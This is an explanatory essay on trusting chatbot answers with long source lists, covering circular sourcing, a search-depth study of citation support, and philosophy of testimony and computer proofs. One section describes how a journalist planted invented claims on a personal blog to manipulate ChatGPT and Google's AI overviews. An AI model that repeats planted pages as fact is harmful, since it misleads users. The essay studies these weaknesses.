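Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent ones. Models from different companies were almost as strongly correlated as models from the same company. The exact number may not apply to newer models, since these date from 2025 or earlier, or to research, which is a broader task than judging sentence pairs. Still, someone who gets the same answer from several chatbots should not treat it as several independent opinions.

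### Circular sourcing and planted pages

In 2008 an American student added a nickname he had made up as a joke, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers picked up the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source. A reader who compared Wikipedia with the newspapers would have found that they agreed, even though every mention came from the student's edit.

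Once Wikipedia cites a newspaper that took the name from Wikipedia, checking the citation no longer helps, because the newspaper really does use the name. Checking dates is more useful. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, so a reader can find when a claim entered an article and look for anyone who made it earlier, which nobody had in the coati's case.

The student's joke spread by accident, but people also plant claims on purpose. In early 2026 Thomas Germain tested how easily this works on chatbots, using the blog post about his invented victory in a hot-dog-eating contest. *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Scientific American's interview with him, reports that ChatGPT, like Google, repeated the claim within 24 hours. Germain also posted about invented traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When the interviewer searched for them during the recording,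 Google's overview described two of them.

At that stage, a single page on Germain's little-visited personal site had been enough to produce the answer. Hardly anybody else had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists, so there was nothing to contradict him. Requiring two independent sources for every claim would have stopped the answer, but Germain could have met a requirement for two pages by writing another post.

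Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later published a rival page that put herself first, but a chatbot still named Germain as the champion. He suspects that his claim had by then gained support from other pages, including blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false. This is his guess about one contest, and the chatbot may have preferred his page for other reasons. But it illustrates one difficulty in counting sources, which is that a count of links doesn't distinguish pages whose writers vouch for a claim from pages that only mention it.

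Companies have more to gain from the technique than journalists do. Germain mentions a study of searches for the best product of some kind, in which about 44% of the time ChatGPT cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first. If ten companies each publish such a list, a chatbot that reads all ten will find ten different winners. Where the lists agree on the other names, the reason may be only that each company knows its competitors.

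Germain expects chatbots to do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because "there's a million sources and they all say the same thing". That expectation is reasonable because of how closely Plato has been studied, not because of the number of sources. Generations of scholars have read him and argued about him, so someone would probably have corrected a plain error about his main ideas. No such group is ready to correct a false claim about a hot-dog contest or a new accounting program.

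### The search-depth experiment

Even where good independent sources exist, a chatbot has to use them properly. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots do this better when they search more. The researchers, from the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave 14 models research questions and asked for reports with links. They say they used 130 questions, but the success rates they report, such as 16.7% and 83.3%, are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

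A program split each report into sentences and matched each sentence with its citations. The researchers then checked every pair for three things: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share that passed the factual check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

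In a further test, the researchers limited how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations that passed the factual check | Claude Opus 4.6: citations that passed the factual check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
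| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant at every setting, so a reader who only clicked on a few links to check for those things would have noticed no change. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has to combine more passages is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong page. Hirsch and colleagues similarly found that errors arise mostly when a model merges several pages.

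The experiment varied the limit on tool calls, not the number of sources, so it does not show directly that more sources cause more errors. One search may return ten pages or none that are useful, and a model might not use all the calls it is allowed. The researchers do not report how many pages the models read or cited at each setting. Reports based on more searching may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. A model limited to two searches can stick to what its two or three pages plainly contain.

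The scoring method may also exaggerate the decline. The researchers counted a citation as a failure if the page contradicted the sentence, did not mention the fact, or left the judge uncertain. The 83% of GPT-5.4's citations that failed at the deepest setting therefore include some for claims that may well be true. The program also scored each page separately, so a sentence that combines a figure from one page with a date from another and cites both can fail twice, because neither page supports the whole sentence. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own. Both rules are harder on reports that combine many pages, and deeper searching is meant to produce such reports.

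The judge is also open to doubt. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but they do not report how often it agreed with people. For the relevance check, they gave it only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. They do not say whether the same limit applied to the factual check. If it did, the judge would have counted a fact on the tenth page of a government report as missing. A judge that was equally strict at every setting could not have produced the decline by itself, but one that made more errors on long documents or complicated sentences might have contributed to it.

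The samples may also be small. GPT-5.4's score of 78.6% at two tool calls could be 11 citations out of 14, though larger samples could give the same figure. In the main test, where the instructions required a minimum amount of searching, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any limit above two. Its sharp drop to 16.7% at 150 calls is therefore weak evidence on its own. Claude's steadier decline, about a fifth of all citations, is more believable and gives a more cautious estimate of the effect. Both models now have successors that may perform better.

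A report can also contain more supported information even when a smaller share of its citations hold up. Suppose a model cites 10 pages at its shallowest setting, and 8 of them support their sentences. At its deepest setting, it cites 100 pages, and 58 do. The longer report contains about seven times as many well-sourced sentences, but it also contains 42 badly sourced ones instead of 2, and the reader cannot tell which they are without opening the links.

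### When a long source list is evidence

A list of sources is good evidence for a claim when several of them support it and their information was obtained in different ways. A newspaper report from the day after a museum opened, a dated photograph of the ceremony and the museum's registration papers would together be strong evidence for the opening date, because a single mistake is unlikely to have affected all three. Thirty travel sites with the same date would add little, because they probably copied it from one another or from Wikipedia.

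Most long lists of sources do not offer this kind of corroboration. Rao and colleagues counted 113 cited pages per question for Google's deep research system, and Wang and colleagues counted 87 checkable statements per report. Together, these counts suggest that the system cites little more than one page per statement, though the two studies used different questions. At that rate, most claims rest on one source, just as they would in a report a tenth as long. The length of the list reflects how much ground the report covers, so it is not a sign that the report is accurate.

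In that situation, a longer list of sources mainly makes the answer harder to check. Each added claim means another page to read, and if the results from PricewaterhouseCoopers hold even roughly, the added citations are less likely to support their sentences.

When several pages do support one claim, knowing how they depend on each other can make checking much easier. If someone traces fifty pages back to three original reports, a reader need only examine those three and confirm that they are separate. The reader could then have excellent grounds for believing the claim without opening most of its sources, which the sceptical argument would require. Those grounds would come from the tracing, not the number of links. Somebody has to do that tracing for each important claim, and if it isn't the reader, the reader will usually have to take it on trust.

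## Whether one can know something without having checked the evidence

People take most of what they believe on trust. Few people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have read the studies, and fewer could judge them. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that such beliefs can be rational. Epistemic dependence means relying on another person's evidence for a belief without having that evidence oneself. If Hardwig is right, a person can judge a human expert's answer accurate without having checked it against its sources. Whether the same is true of a chatbot's answer depends on what makes it rational to rely on the expert.

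### Hardwig's argument

The argument concerns an expert, A, and a layperson, B, and covers only claims for which there is evidence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's beliefs depend on more evidence than that person could ever gather or understand.
2. B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim.
3. If B refused to rely on experts and worked everything out alone, B's beliefs would be worse.
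4. So B can be rational in believing the claim on A's word, without having A's evidence.

Nobody could gather the evidence for everything they believe, because they lack the time and, for some beliefs, the ability. Hardwig can imagine gathering it for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. He also believes that relativity is correct, but he struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that no amount of study would enable him to judge the physics.

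When B believes a claim because A made it, B's good reasons are about A rather than the claim itself. B may know that A trained as a cardiologist, has spent years on the relevant research and has the respect of other cardiologists. These are reasons to believe A even if B has not done the research, could not do it, and could not assess or understand A's results.

Hardwig accepts that people can read up on a few subjects and decide for themselves, but he says that someone who did this for every subject would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". B can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but that means relying on more experts. If relying on experts were irrational, people would become less rational as their society discovered more, because each person would understand a smaller share of the evidence bearing on their beliefs.

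Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to believe an expert who has a financial interest in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can detect a colleague's bias by testing the arguments. Hardwig says that when the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend judgement or admit to choosing on some basis other than reason.

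Under this argument, B may rely on C, who relies on A, but the chain must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a claim just by finding out what other people believe. The "Brazilian aardvark" does not meet this requirement, because its chain of sources ended with a student who had made the name up.

### A physics paper with 99 authors

On the traditional account, a person knows something if they believe it, have good enough reasons to believe it, and are right. Hardwig asks whether a person can know something when other people have all the evidence for it. His main example is a 1983 physics paper by 99 authors about charmed particles, which exist only very briefly.

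William Bugg, one of the authors, told him how the team did the work. People spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places divided up the analysis. They looked through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 promising events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the analysis took 180 person-years and the whole experiment took 280, or seven working lives of 40 years each.

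One person could not have done all the work, even with more time. The authors were experimentalists, who could not have made the changes to theory that their results might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. A few authors drafted the paper and the team met to argue over it, but many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

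Hardwig reduces this kind of work to a schema with five people:

- A knows that *m*.
- B knows that *n*.
- C knows that A knows that *m*, and that if *m*, then *o*.
- D knows that B knows that *n*, that C knows that *o*, and that if *n* and *o*, then *p*.
- E knows that D knows that *p*.

For instance, A might measure the strength of a particle beam (*m*). C uses A's figure to work out how many collisions could have occurred (*o*). B counts the charmed particles in photographs (*n*). D combines the count with the number of collisions to find how often a collision produces such a particle (*p*), and E reads the result in a journal. D has seen neither the beam measurements nor the photographs, and E has seen only the paper. If there is no other way to find out *p*, does anybody know it?

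If nobody knows *p*, then much of modern science is not knowledge, a conclusion Hardwig finds unattractive. He offers two alternatives. One is that D and E know *p* without having all the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that no individual knows *p*, but the community of A, B, C, D and E does. E could then say "we know" but not "I know". This second alternative keeps the old idea that whoever knows a claim must have the evidence for it, but gives up the idea that a knower is always a person. In 1985 Hardwig left the choice to his readers.

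### Whether an expert's word is evidence

The choice is awkward partly because Hardwig also believes that an expert's word gives a layperson a good reason to believe a claim but no evidence for it. He argues that the case for the claim doesn't get stronger when the layperson learns that the expert has evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that the layperson's good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons is itself evidence for the claim.

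Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, supports this reply with probability theory. Suppose an astrophysicist asserts a claim about black holes. Let *E* be the fact that she asserts it, *K* the proposition that she has strong evidence for it, and *P* the claim itself. Moretti treats one thing as evidence for another if learning it should raise a person's confidence in the other. He then uses a theorem which says that *E* raises the probability of *P* if three conditions hold:

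- *E* makes *K* more likely. Experts who assert something usually have evidence for it.
- *K* makes *P* more likely. Claims with strong evidence behind them are more often true.
- Once a person knows whether *K* is true, learning *E* does not make *P* less likely.

The last condition is needed because being a reason for something does not always carry over from one step to the next. With made-up numbers, suppose that a layperson gives *K* a 20% chance before the announcement and 90% after it, and that *P* has a 95% chance of being true if the astrophysicist has strong evidence and 40% if she does not. Before the announcement the probability of *P* is:

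0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 51%

Afterwards it is:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5%

A layperson who learns only that an expert believes something about black holes should still become far more confident that it is true. Moretti limits this result to the natural sciences and mathematics, because a famous economist who predicts a fall in share prices may cause one.

This result weakens Hardwig's argument but does not show that his observation was mistaken. A colleague who has already studied the astrophysicist's data learns little from her announcement, and in that sense the case for the claim is no stronger. But the announcement is news to a layperson who has not seen the data. Moretti considers a similar defence, in which "evidence" means evidence for the whole community, and replies that this makes the thesis much less interesting, because courts and most philosophers use the word to mean what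 supports a belief for a particular person.

Moretti, following Almassi, also finds a problem within Hardwig's own view. Hardwig stresses that experts mostly rely on other experts. If an expert's word is never evidence, then many experts have no evidence for what they assert, and a layperson who thinks they do is wrong. Treating testimony as evidence removes this problem. E then has evidence for *p*, though of a different kind from A's, and could know *p* without any change to the traditional account of knowledge.

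### Whether individuals have enough evidence

In *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, Boaz Miller says these replies miss Hardwig's point. He argues that a layperson may well have some evidence, but knowledge needs enough of it, and for many beliefs only the community has enough. He uses a famous experiment to show why.

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that the sun bends starlight by a certain amount, which astronomers can measure during an eclipse. In 1919 Arthur Eddington announced that photographs from expeditions to West Africa and Brazil had confirmed the prediction. According to two historians of science, he had discarded 18 plates from Brazil without good reason, and the full data favoured Newton, though another historian disputes this. Miller imagines a reader called Hyde, who sees the news in a New York Times headline and comes to believe that Einstein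 was right. Miller also imagines a reader called Jekyll, who sees the same headline and forms the same belief in a slightly different world, where Eddington's team did the experiment properly and the results did support Einstein.

Jekyll and Hyde have the same evidence, a newspaper report, and both believe something true. Miller holds that Jekyll knows Einstein was right but Hyde does not. Nothing about the two readers explains this difference, so it must come from the evidence that Eddington and his colleagues had.

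Someone could reply that Jekyll doesn't know either, because Eddington would have announced the same result whatever the plates showed. Miller answers that such cases are too common to dismiss. In a survey of about 3,200 scientists, 0.3% admitted to falsifying data, but 15.5% admitted to dropping data points on a gut feeling that they were inaccurate. Miller says that if Jekyll lacks knowledge, so do most people who believe what scientists tell them. The survey makes the worry reasonable, but it doesn't measure how often scientists would have announced their results without good evidence.

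One could also say that Hyde had enough evidence and was merely unlucky. Philosophers call such situations Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who described people with good reasons for beliefs that turn out true only by chance. Miller replies that Hyde's situation is no coincidence, because career pressures in science regularly produce cases like it. This reply is less convincing, because Hyde's belief was still true only because Einstein happened to be right, even if career pressures may explain why Eddington announced a result his data did not support.

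The sceptical argument is weak whichever side of this dispute is right. Its first premise is that a reader must check the evidence to be justified, but neither side thinks Jekyll has to examine the photographic plates. Miller allows that accepting someone's word may take less justification than knowing what they say. He insists only that somebody must have good enough evidence for the reader to have knowledge.

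### How a layperson can choose between experts

B still needs a way to tell which experts to believe. Philosophers disagree about how much B needs to know about a speaker in advance. David Hume thought that people may trust what others say because they have often found it to be true. C.A.J. Coady objected that nobody has checked nearly enough of what others say to justify that trust, since many people have never seen a baby born or examined how blood circulates. Others hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* gives the example of an airport departure announcement. Passengers are surely justified in believing it, though they know nothing about the announcer's record.

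When experts disagree, even a trusting listener has to choose which to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on a 2001 paper by Alvin Goldman, describes four methods for choosing and a difficulty with each.

| Method | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Compare the experts' arguments | A layperson may not understand them |
| Compare their training and credentials | A layperson may not know what these are worth |
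| Count how many other experts agree with each | They may all have learned from the same teacher |
| Check whether each has been right before | A layperson can check only some kinds of claim |

Past success is the best of these where available. A person who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse comes when she said it would, and an investor can wait three years to find out whether a broker was right about the market. Miller points out that success is a poor guide to theory, since craftsmen once made excellent steel by a process that included magical exorcism. A good record may also tempt an expert to cut corners, because other people check less, and Miller thinks Eddington's reputation helped him in this way. Goldman himself conceded that at the frontiers of science it is very hard to find an outcome that everyone accepts as a test.

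Waiting for more reports to agree may not help either. Many experiments are too expensive to repeat, so later reports on them all rely on the same experiment. Miller compares this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its stories are true.

### A chatbot in the place of D

In Hardwig's schema, D combines what other people have found out. A chatbot that writes a synthesised answer does the same job. Suppose a woman of 75 asks one whether a new drug for high blood pressure prevents strokes. One page describes a trial in people under 60, in which the drug lowered blood pressure by 10 points. Another describes a study of people over 70 who took older drugs, in which those whose blood pressure fell by 10 points had a quarter fewer strokes. The chatbot links to both pages and writes that the new drug cuts the risk of stroke by about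 a quarter in people over 70. (The drug and the figures are invented.)

| Claim | Who has evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The new drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in people under 60 | The team that ran the trial |
| With older drugs, people over 70 whose blood pressure fell by 10 points had a quarter fewer strokes | The team that did the study |
| If both claims are true, the new drug cuts strokes by a quarter in people over 70 | Possibly nobody |

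The last row, the joining step, assumes that the drug works as well at 75 as at 55, and that lowering blood pressure with this drug prevents strokes as effectively as lowering it with the older ones. It also assumes that the fall in blood pressure was what prevented the strokes in the study. Neither page provides evidence for all three assumptions.

Hardwig's schema also includes a step that joins separate findings, but D knows that if *n* and *o* are true, then *p* is true. Likewise, C knows that *o* follows from *m*. A cardiologist who combined the trial and the study in a review article would be expected to have reasons for thinking that the results carry over. When a chatbot combines them, each team can vouch for its own work, but there may be nobody who can vouch for the inference that joins the two.

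Some joining steps don't have this problem because a researcher has already published the conclusion and the chatbot is only repeating it. Others are simple enough for readers to check. For example, anyone who noticed the dates could have corrected Gemini's subtraction of small-boat arrivals. The difficult steps are those that need expert judgement and that no expert has made.

Hardwig's premise that there is more evidence than one person could gather or understand still holds when a chatbot takes D's place, and chatbots that read hundreds of pages make this more obvious. The woman can also still have good reasons to believe that the trial team has good reasons for its claim, perhaps because a respected journal published the trial. But she now also needs to be confident that the chatbot has reported the trial correctly. The studies of deep research systems suggest that this is safer to assume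 when a model summarises one page than when it merges several.

The premise that refusing to rely on others would leave a person with worse beliefs supports using a chatbot mainly when there is no better source at hand, or when consulting one would take more time or money than the question is worth. Hardwig compares an expert's opinion with a layperson's own guess. A chatbot may well do better than a guess, but the woman could also ask her doctor or look for a review article by specialists, and she would still be relying on others.

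The condition most at risk is that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain for each half of the stroke claim ends with a research team, but the chain for the step joining them may end with the chatbot. If the chatbot doesn't have good reasons for that step, neither of Hardwig's conclusions lets us say that the claim is known. The woman cannot know it through someone else, because nobody else knows it, and the community does not know it either, because none of its members has evidence that the results carry over. Mathematicians and scientists accept some results that no single person could check, but in those cases somebody has taken responsibility for each part, including the parts that connect the others.

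Suppose a kidney specialist who has never thought about strokes has data showing that the new drug works equally well at any age, and other researchers have settled the remaining doubts. The community would then have all the evidence it needs, but nobody would have put it together. It would be strange to say that the doctors knew the chatbot's claim before any of them had thought of it. Miller's view does not settle whether the claim would count as known, because he treats the community's evidence as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

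Human experts also have something to lose. A cardiologist could damage her career by publishing a careless inference, which gives her readers some reassurance. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) notes that errors have no such consequences for a language model. The company that runs the chatbot may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but it did not consider the particular inference before the chatbot made it. Even among humans, fear for one's reputation does not always prevent errors. Miller writes that thousands of economists cited an influential study of public debt before a graduate student found major errors in its calculations in 2013.

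### Whether a chatbot is a testifier

One might justify believing the chatbot by treating it as a testifier, like the cardiologist. Pritchard (2026) rejects this in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. He distinguishes trusting a person from trusting an object. A friend who lets someone down has betrayed their trust, whereas a car that won't start has only disappointed them. He proposes that to be trusted as a person, an informant must at least present what they believe to be true. He thinks a language model cannot meet this condition because it does not understand what it writes and so cannot believe it.

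Pritchard illustrates the condition with a schoolteacher from a book by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. The teacher is a creationist who teaches evolution very well because her job requires it. Pritchard thinks a pupil who found out would feel betrayed, but he says her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. This matters for the woman asking about strokes, who wants to know whether she can rely on the chatbot's answer and probably would not care whether it was sincere.

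Whether language models understand anything is also controversial. Pritchard acknowledges some dissent, and the work he cites on the point dates from 2019 to 2025, before the current models. Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, that a system's behavior is what matters. In their view, if it reliably avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and corrects its mistakes, it does what an honest person does, whatever is happening inside it.

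Even if a chatbot can be a testifier, the woman's position improves less than one might expect. On Hardwig's account, she needs good reasons to believe that the chatbot has good reasons for its claim, and it may have none for supposing that a trial in younger people applies to her. She also cannot simply trust it as passengers trust an airport announcement. Such trust is justified only when there is no reason for doubt, and these systems are known to make mistakes when they merge sources.

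### Whether a chatbot is a reliable instrument

According to reliabilism, a theory Goldman developed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs. Marchal and colleagues note that on such views an AI system does not need to understand truth to give justified answers, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. People already trust thermometers without supposing that they believe anything. Nobody would then have to vouch for the joining step if the system had a good record of making such steps.

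The record has to be for the right kind of task. In Oumi's test, 91% of Google's overviews gave the correct answer to a factual question, but this reveals little about how often a chatbot is right to apply a trial in younger people to older ones. Suppose that a system reports a single finding correctly 95% of the time and makes a sound joining step 80% of the time, and that these errors are independent. The chance that both findings and the joining step are all sound is:

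0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 72%

If one of them was wrong, the conclusion might still be true, but the reader would be right only by luck. Someone who knew only the 95% figure would be much too confident.

A record is also harder to compile for joining steps than for facts. Nobody can look up whether the new drug prevents a quarter of strokes in people over 70, because no one has run the trial. Goldman describes the same difficulty at the frontiers of science. Researchers could partly get round it by giving a chatbot only the early evidence on older drugs, asking it to predict their effect on strokes, and comparing its answers with what later trials found. They would have to make sure that the model had not been trained on reports of those trials. A good score would give the woman some reason to believe the answer, even though neither she nor anyone else had assessed the joining step in her case.

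Such a score would apply only to the system tested. A thermometer works much the same way from one year to the next, but companies often replace their models, and the same chatbot may search different pages at different times. The instrument view is in principle a promising answer to the sceptical argument, but it needs measurements, and few of these exist for conclusions drawn from several sources.

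### Whether reliability is enough

Pritchard accepts that generative AI is generally reliable but denies that anyone can gain knowledge simply by trusting it. He says trustworthy sources must also be safe, meaning they could not easily have been wrong. A reliable source can be unsafe, like a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw. A skydiver would be unwise to trust it.

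Pritchard's other example is a lottery. Someone who reasons from the odds that their ticket has lost will almost certainly be right, but they don't know it, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently for the ticket to win. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because such newspapers take great care to print the right numbers. Pritchard argues that relying on generative AI is like reasoning from the odds. It usually gives correct answers because it has learned to imitate people who do, but it is indifferent to the truth and can easily produce something false. His evidence is that chatbots hallucinate, sometimes inventing sources, and readily admit the error when a user points it out.

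The weak point in this argument is the inference that a chatbot could easily be wrong because it is indifferent to the truth. A thermometer is also indifferent to the truth, but a good one could not easily be wrong about the temperature. How easily a chatbot could be wrong depends on the system and the question. A current chatbot is very unlikely to get the capital of France wrong, and one that copies a figure from an official page is less likely to get it wrong than one that works from memory. Pritchard's conclusion is more convincing for the stroke claim. The chatbot had no evidence that the trial's results applied to older people, so even if the claim is true, it could easily have been false.

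The standard may also rule out too much. If Miller is right about how often scientists cut corners, some of what people learn from experts could easily have been wrong too. Pritchard could reply that experts at least try to be accurate, but safety depends only on how easily a source could be wrong.

Even if Pritchard's argument succeeds, it gives limited support to the sceptical argument, which is about justified belief, not knowledge. The ticket holder doesn't know that the ticket has lost, but is justified in being almost sure of it, and would be foolish to take out a mortgage in the hope of winning. Likewise, a person might be justified in believing a reliable chatbot without knowing that what it says is true. Pritchard goes further and says it is inappropriate to rely on an unsafe source at all. This seems right for parachutes, where one failure is fatal, but too strict for most questions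 people ask chatbots.

He does allow that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they have independent support for what it says, for example from checking it for errors. But the woman checking the stroke claim could open both links, find that each page contains the figure the chatbot took from it, and be no closer to knowing whether the drug would help her. She would learn more from a trial in older people, or from asking her doctor whether results in younger patients usually apply to older ones.

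### What would make a chatbot worth trusting

Marchal and colleagues set out three conditions an AI system should meet before people rely on it for knowledge. It should be demonstrably competent in the subject and able to tell established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, which they say current models often confuse. Its claims should be falsifiable, meaning stated in a way that lets others show them to be wrong. And it should behave as a conscientious person would, by being truthful, admitting what it does not know and changing its view when the evidence changes.

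The falsifiability condition would help most with the stroke claim. Marchal and colleagues want systems to explain on request how they reached a conclusion, how much weight they gave to conflicting evidence and what would make the conclusion fail. A chatbot that met this condition would add that its figure assumes the drug works as well in older people as in younger ones. The chatbot would still have no evidence for the assumption, but the woman would know what to ask her doctor, and the doctor could answer without reading either page.

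Current systems fall short of this. Marchal and colleagues concede that it is largely unclear how models weigh conflicting sources, and that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story about an answer it reached in some other way. A stated assumption might therefore not be the one that affected the answer. This matters less for the reader than it seems, because the doctor can judge whether the conclusion follows from the two studies and the assumption, however the model reached it. Marchal and colleagues also point out that human experts are trustworthy partly because of institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and that AI systems will need equivalents. These are proposals from a company that sells such systems, and the paper does not test them.

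Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that better behaviour would solve the problem. They use "Epistemia" to mean a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluating evidence. A search engine gives people a list of pages to compare, but a chatbot turns the pages into one fluent text and leaves readers feeling that they know something without having judged anything. They say the harm occurs even when the answer is correct. If the new drug really does prevent a quarter of strokes, the woman has still accepted a finished sentence that doesn't show the gap between the two studies.

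As it stands, this criticism applies to human experts too. Hardwig's layperson also accepts conclusions without evaluating the evidence, and Hardwig gives good reasons for thinking that this is often rational. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that an expert has evaluated the evidence on the layperson's behalf. That difference matters for the step that joins the two findings, but not for the findings themselves, because the research teams evaluated those before the chatbot repeated them.

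They also understate what language models can do. They write that these models cannot monitor their own uncertainty at all, but Marchal and colleagues cite studies that found the beginnings of this ability, though models are still often overconfident. Their complaint about the fluent text holds even for a very capable model. A sentence that joins two studies looks much like one that reports two findings side by side, because each is a confident statement followed by two links. Someone would have to find the joining steps in a long report before any doctor could vouch for them.

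## How results too large for one person to survey have been accepted

Long before chatbots existed, mathematicians and climate scientists had to decide whether to accept results that no one person could check. A proof, report or body of evidence is surveyable if one competent person can check it from start to finish. According to *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026), Ludwig Wittgenstein made surveyability a central concern in his writing on mathematical proof. Surveyability became a practical problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem.

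### The four-colour theorem

Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes how Alfred Kempe tried to prove it in 1879. He supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. Any such map must contain at least one arrangement from a short list. Kempe argued that for each arrangement, one could remove a region, colour the rest with four colours, and put the region back without needing a fifth. That would contradict the supposition, so no such map could exist.

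Any mathematician could follow Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem from start to finish, but it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood noticed that it failed for a region with five neighbours. A proof that one person can check can therefore be wrong, even after many competent people have had the chance to read it.

Appel and Haken followed Kempe's plan with a list of 1,482 arrangements and used computers at the University of Illinois to deal with each one. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes their account of what a reader faces: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computing.

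In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what counts as a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians traditionally expect a proof to be convincing, surveyable and formalisable, meaning that someone could write it out in a formal language.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime.
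3. Confidence in that part rests on experience of how well computers work, much as confidence in an experiment rests on experience of the equipment.
4. So people know the theorem partly from experience, and the concept of proof has to change to allow for this.

Tymoczko accepted that people know the theorem. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), he thought this knowledge depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true results. The mathematician Oscar Lanford did not readily grant this premise. He held that anyone using a computer in a proof must prove the program correct, and also understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works.

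Several philosophers replied that long human proofs rest on trust too. Paul Teller accused Tymoczko of confusing a proof with the checking of it. He thought a proof by a good mathematician or a computer was still a proof in the ordinary sense, even if he could not follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine does it. Appel remembered that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation.

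These replies refute the idea that computers introduced trust into mathematics. They do not show that the trust is always deserved. Whether it is depends on how often the person or machine makes mistakes. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

Secco and Pereira also point out that Tymoczko used "survey" in two senses, sometimes for taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes for checking every step. Mathematicians can see why Appel and Haken's plan would prove the theorem, even though they cannot check each step by hand. Readers of a deep research report often have the opposite problem, because they can compare any one sentence with its source but cannot see whether the sources together justify the conclusion.

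The dispute died down as computers became familiar and the proof became simpler. In the 1980s a student named Ulrich Schmidt found an error, but Appel and Haken argued that it did not threaten the result. In 1997 another team's proof needed only 633 arrangements, and mathematicians accepted it immediately, according to Quanta Magazine. Another computer proof, posted in March 2026, uses 8,202. A 2016 proof on a problem about Pythagorean triples is an even more extreme case, because it fills almost 200 terabytes and nobody has read it, though a program has checked it.

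### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of the available space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson produced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with three bodies of computer calculation. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct every time. They became strongly convinced that the approach was sound but could not certify the whole proof, which appeared in full in 2006 without that certification.

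Hales had by then started a project called Flyspeck to produce a proof that a machine could check. The team used proof assistants, programs that accept a statement as a theorem only if it follows by fixed rules from statements they have already accepted. The main one, HOL Light, has ten basic rules and three axioms. Its kernel, the part that enforces them, is only a few hundred lines long.

The proof starts from the assumption that a denser packing exists. Such a packing would have to contain a small cluster of balls that matches one of a finite list of networks of points and lines. The team had to show that the list was complete and that no cluster matching a network on it could satisfy all the geometrical conditions.

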